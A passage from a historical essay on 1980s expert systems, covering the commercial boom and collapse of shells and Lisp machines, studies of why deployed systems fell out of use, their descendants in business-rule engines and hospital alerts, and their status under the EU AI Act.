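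The language models in that study, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, are now long out of date. According to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, an April 2026 study from the same hospital group found that newer models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had full information about the patient. But more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses, which is what a physician needs early in a case. The two studies used different cases, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but DXplain has very probably lost its advantage in naming the disease. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI* suggests having a language model pick the findings out of a physician's notes and pass them to a program like DXplain.

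### The boom

Companies in the 1980s paid more attention to the money XCON was apparently saving Digital than to medical trials. New firms offered to build similar systems or sell tools for building them. Feigenbaum helped found two of the best known, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Their main product was the shell, an inference engine with a rule editor but no rules, like the earlier EMYCIN.

Shells varied widely in price. VP-Expert, for personal computers, cost $249 and had sold about 60,000 copies by early 1990, many of them to schools. Shells for workstations mostly cost between $5,000 and $8,000. The most elaborate shells were written in Lisp, the favorite programming language of American AI researchers, and many customers ran them on Lisp machines, which were workstations with hardware designed for that language. Companies such as Symbolics and Texas Instruments made these machines, which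 could cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that would run logic programs and draw inferences quickly. Many Americans feared that Japan would take over computing as it had taken over consumer electronics. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing program, planned at about a billion dollars over ten years. Feigenbaum later recalled that the program's themes included parallel computing and moving expert systems into military use, and that the military work brought in contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed. American computer companies had already formed the research consortium in Austin where Cyc began.

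In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a recorded discussion among founders of the industry, Brad Allen of the tool company Inference says that the company was taking in a million dollars a month one month after it shipped its product. He now calls that an illusion, because the buyers were early adopters, many with government money, who wanted to find out what the technology could do. Many then decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

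Britain's own response to Japan was the Alvey program. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British businesses for the program and found that the expert systems in operation were relatively simple. They agreed with a market analyst that expensive American workstations had made little impact in Britain and that British shells for personal computers dominated the market.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Despite the enthusiasm for expert systems, the consultancy Butler Cox (1983) told its clients that they were still primitive and correctly predicted that they wouldn't revolutionize data processing in the next five years. Butler Cox (1987) then called them a major step forward and urged companies to use a "limited window" in which they could gain an advantage over competitors, although the makers of Lisp machines were already in trouble.

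The market research firm INPUT (1985) repeated Ada Lovelace's remark about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, that people first overrate such inventions and then undervalue them. INPUT was certain that expert systems would follow the same pattern but couldn't tell how far along it they were. The prediction fairly describes what followed, but it was of little use to investors without dates.

The boldest market forecasts were badly wrong. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, mentions one of $4 billion that was too high by an order of magnitude. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter from Cutter Information Corp., puts American toolmakers' income from products at $67.5 million in 1988 and $80.5 million in 1989, with perhaps another 30% from consulting. The editors based these figures on what vendors told them and admitted that no single one was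 likely to be correct. A rival report's estimates were about twice as high, but still far below $4 billion.

The newsletter's own forecasts for 1989 were also too high:

| Type of tool | Forecast sales, 1989 | Estimated sales, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| For workstations and larger personal-computer projects | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| For mainframes | 400 | 237 |
| Written in Lisp | 1,100 | 970 |

Its editor, Paul Harmon, was still optimistic. By then American companies were using several hundred substantial systems and several thousand smaller ones for jobs such as running help desks and finding faults in equipment. The newsletter declared that "the AI winter is over" and predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be even better than 1990. At the museum in 2018, Harmon recalled the whole market fading at about the same time and said that the business model had been wrong from the start.

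### The fall

The Lisp machine business failed first. By 1987 ordinary workstations and personal computers could run Lisp well enough for most purposes, at a much lower price. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics, the market leader, followed in 1993.

Several toolmakers also went out of business in 1987 and 1988. According to the newsletter, the survivors' income from the cheapest tools fell from $11 million in 1988 to $6.5 million in 1989, while their income from mainframe tools doubled to $22 million. Total income grew by nearly a fifth, so the industry was still growing two years after the Lisp machine makers got into trouble. But small companies could no longer easily make money in it. Customers wanted one tool that ran on all their computers, and few vendors could supply it.

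Most of the companies that lasted changed what they sold. Inference moved into software for managing customer relations. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, IntelliCorp turned to object-oriented programming, a way of organizing ordinary software that suited its product better. Teknowledge became a developer of custom software.

Public funding shrank too. New managers at DARPA's computing office cut spending on AI starting in 1987. Brian McCune, who built systems for the military, remembers a discussion in 1989 about whether to end that spending. Supporters pointed to a single logistics program which, they said, had saved the Defense Department enough to pay for 25 years of AI research, and the funding continued. Japan's project ended in 1992. It had built working parallel machines, but there was little commercial demand for them because ordinary computers had improved so much.

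### What happened to the early systems

The failure of a toolmaker doesn't show whether its customers' systems were any good, but Gill investigated the systems directly. Starting from a 1987 catalog of commercial expert systems, Gill traced an important subset by telephone and gathered detailed information on each system. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving.

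Gill found that the most significant reasons systems disappeared were managerial: users didn't accept a system, the company couldn't keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities changed. Failure to meet technical or economic objectives was generally not the cause.

This is the best available evidence on why working systems fell out of use, and it counts against the simple explanation that they gave bad advice. It is consistent with *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, which found published records of 440 business systems in use. Many had cut tasks from days to hours or minutes. But companies seldom publish accounts of systems that disappointed them, so the survey can't show how typical these results were.

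Gill's study has no comparison group of ordinary business programs from the same years, many of which must also have disappeared by 1992, so it is hard to say how bad a survival rate of one-third is. The study also began with a catalog of commercial applications, which would tend to leave out projects that failed before producing a system. If technical limits mostly stopped systems from being finished, the study would miss most of the failures they caused.

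### Rival explanations

Technical limits probably did their harm at that earlier stage. Feigenbaum visited Japan in 1987 and asked the president of Fujitsu's laboratories, an enthusiast for AI, what message to take home. The president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Denny Brown of Teknowledge agreed at the museum that the work was difficult. Teknowledge had built a system that looked for signs of fraud in car dealers' accounts, and a trial version, run on old records, detected an $8 million bankruptcy about a year before it happened. But building such systems took Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI, and there weren't many of them.

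The tools did little to help with this. Douglas Lenat, who advised Inference, said customers typically began by switching off the advanced features of the company's shell, including truth maintenance, because they didn't understand them. Feigenbaum said of the companies, "We were selling reasoning, not answers." They sold inference engines and left customers to supply the knowledge, despite his principle that knowledge matters more than method.

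Maintenance is harder to classify as a managerial or technical problem. Feigenbaum put the cost of keeping Digital's configuration system up to date at $2.7 million a year in 1987. That was only about a tenth of what the system was supposedly saving, so Digital had good reason to pay it. A smaller company might have had one employee who understood the rules. If that person left, the rules would slowly go out of date, and this would appear in Gill's survey as a failure to retain developers. The cause is managerial, but it would matter less if the rules were easier for someone else to take over. Gill's managerial causes and the technical difficulties described earlier therefore partly overlap.

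Cheaper general-purpose hardware explains the end of Lisp machines very well, but it is a poor explanation for the rest of the decline. Sales of expert-system tools moved to personal computers and mainframes, and then that market faded too. It should have flourished if hardware prices had been the main obstacle. In Britain, most buyers had used personal computers all along, so the market there never depended much on Lisp machines.

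Poor management may explain why a particular expert-system company failed, but it hardly explains why none became as successful as Oracle did in databases. Some of the founders blamed management. Feigenbaum said that AI was too obscure in the early 1980s to attract first-rate executives, and IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. The moderator, Burt Grad, suggested that the founders were too academic to run businesses. But academics also founded companies that did very well in networking and databases, and the less academic vendors of personal-computer and mainframe shells did no better.

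More generally, vendors had trouble selling to the right department. The early customers were research groups with money to experiment. The staff who ran a corporation's main computers were much harder to persuade, because a breakdown could cost the company millions and get them fired. When Feigenbaum tried to get IntelliCorp's software from Shell's researchers to its operating departments, the manager in charge of information systems thought putting Lisp on the company's machines was crazy.

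The founders disagreed about whether demand had ever been large enough. Harmon thought that few companies needed a full expert system and pointed out that the demand hadn't appeared in the decades since. Lenat and others instead blamed the tools, the training and the marketing. Harmon's argument is strong for systems that capture a rare expert's judgment, but much weaker for rules in general, because companies kept using rules under other names.

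Feigenbaum recalls that some Oracle employees attended one of his day-long tutorials in the mid-1980s and had decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could put rules inside their own database product. The 1990 newsletter predicted that even the term "expert system" would soon disappear. The absorption of rules into other software explains why the industry vanished more completely than the technique. It doesn't explain why two-thirds of the systems Gill studied stopped being used, since a company that moves its rules into a database still has to keep them up to date.

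These causes probably combined to produce the decline. Getting knowledge from experts was slow, which kept the number of systems small. Keeping that knowledge current required particular people and steady support, which many companies didn't provide. Toolmakers had expanded to serve a market inflated by research budgets. When those budgets shrank, larger software companies could easily copy simple rules.

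### Where rules work now

In the 1990s several of the old toolmakers began selling software for what they called business rules. Their customers were mostly banks, insurers and government agencies that already had manuals full of procedures, which are much easier to collect than an expert's knowledge. Specialists rewrote the manuals as if-then rules and used an inference engine to enforce them. Harmon recalls that the bank Wells Fargo once had about 300 people working on its rules.

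Rule engines often descend directly from the systems described earlier. Drools, a widely used open-source rule engine, uses a matching method developed from Forgy's Rete algorithm. A lender can use such an engine to decide which loan applications to refer to a person, and can change a threshold without rewriting the rest of its software.

Tax and benefits programs suit expert systems for the same reason. The law supplies the rules, people with the same facts must get the same result, and officials may have to justify each decision. Direct File worked this way until the US tax authority closed it. Peter Friedland, another of the museum's panelists, counted the commercial program TurboTax as a descendant of expert systems.

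Hospitals use rules mainly for alerts, such as a warning when a physician prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. Alerts avoid most of the problems that kept MYCIN out of clinical use. They take their facts from the electronic record, so nobody has to type answers to 60 questions, and they interrupt the physician only when a rule fires. Their task is also much narrower than MYCIN's, because each alert checks one aspect of a physician's treatment plan instead of trying to produce the plan.

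### Legal status in Europe

Whether software of this kind counts as AI now matters in the European Union, because the AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition. Under that definition, a system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. It "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a rule base isn't excluded merely because it never learns.

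The Commission's 2025 guidelines recognize two broad families of techniques that allow such inference. One is machine learning, and the other is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which a system reasons from facts, rules and relationships that people have encoded. MYCIN appears to belong to the second family, despite the inconsistency described earlier between the guidelines and the Act's recital on rules written by people.

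For many systems the answer makes little practical difference, since the Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. One of these is the use of AI by public authorities to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Robodebt was used to reclaim benefits, but a lawyer could plausibly argue that its income averaging was simple calculation and not inference. A benefits system with an inference engine and several hundred carefully checked rules would therefore be more likely to fall under the Act than Robodebt, which sent out false debts.
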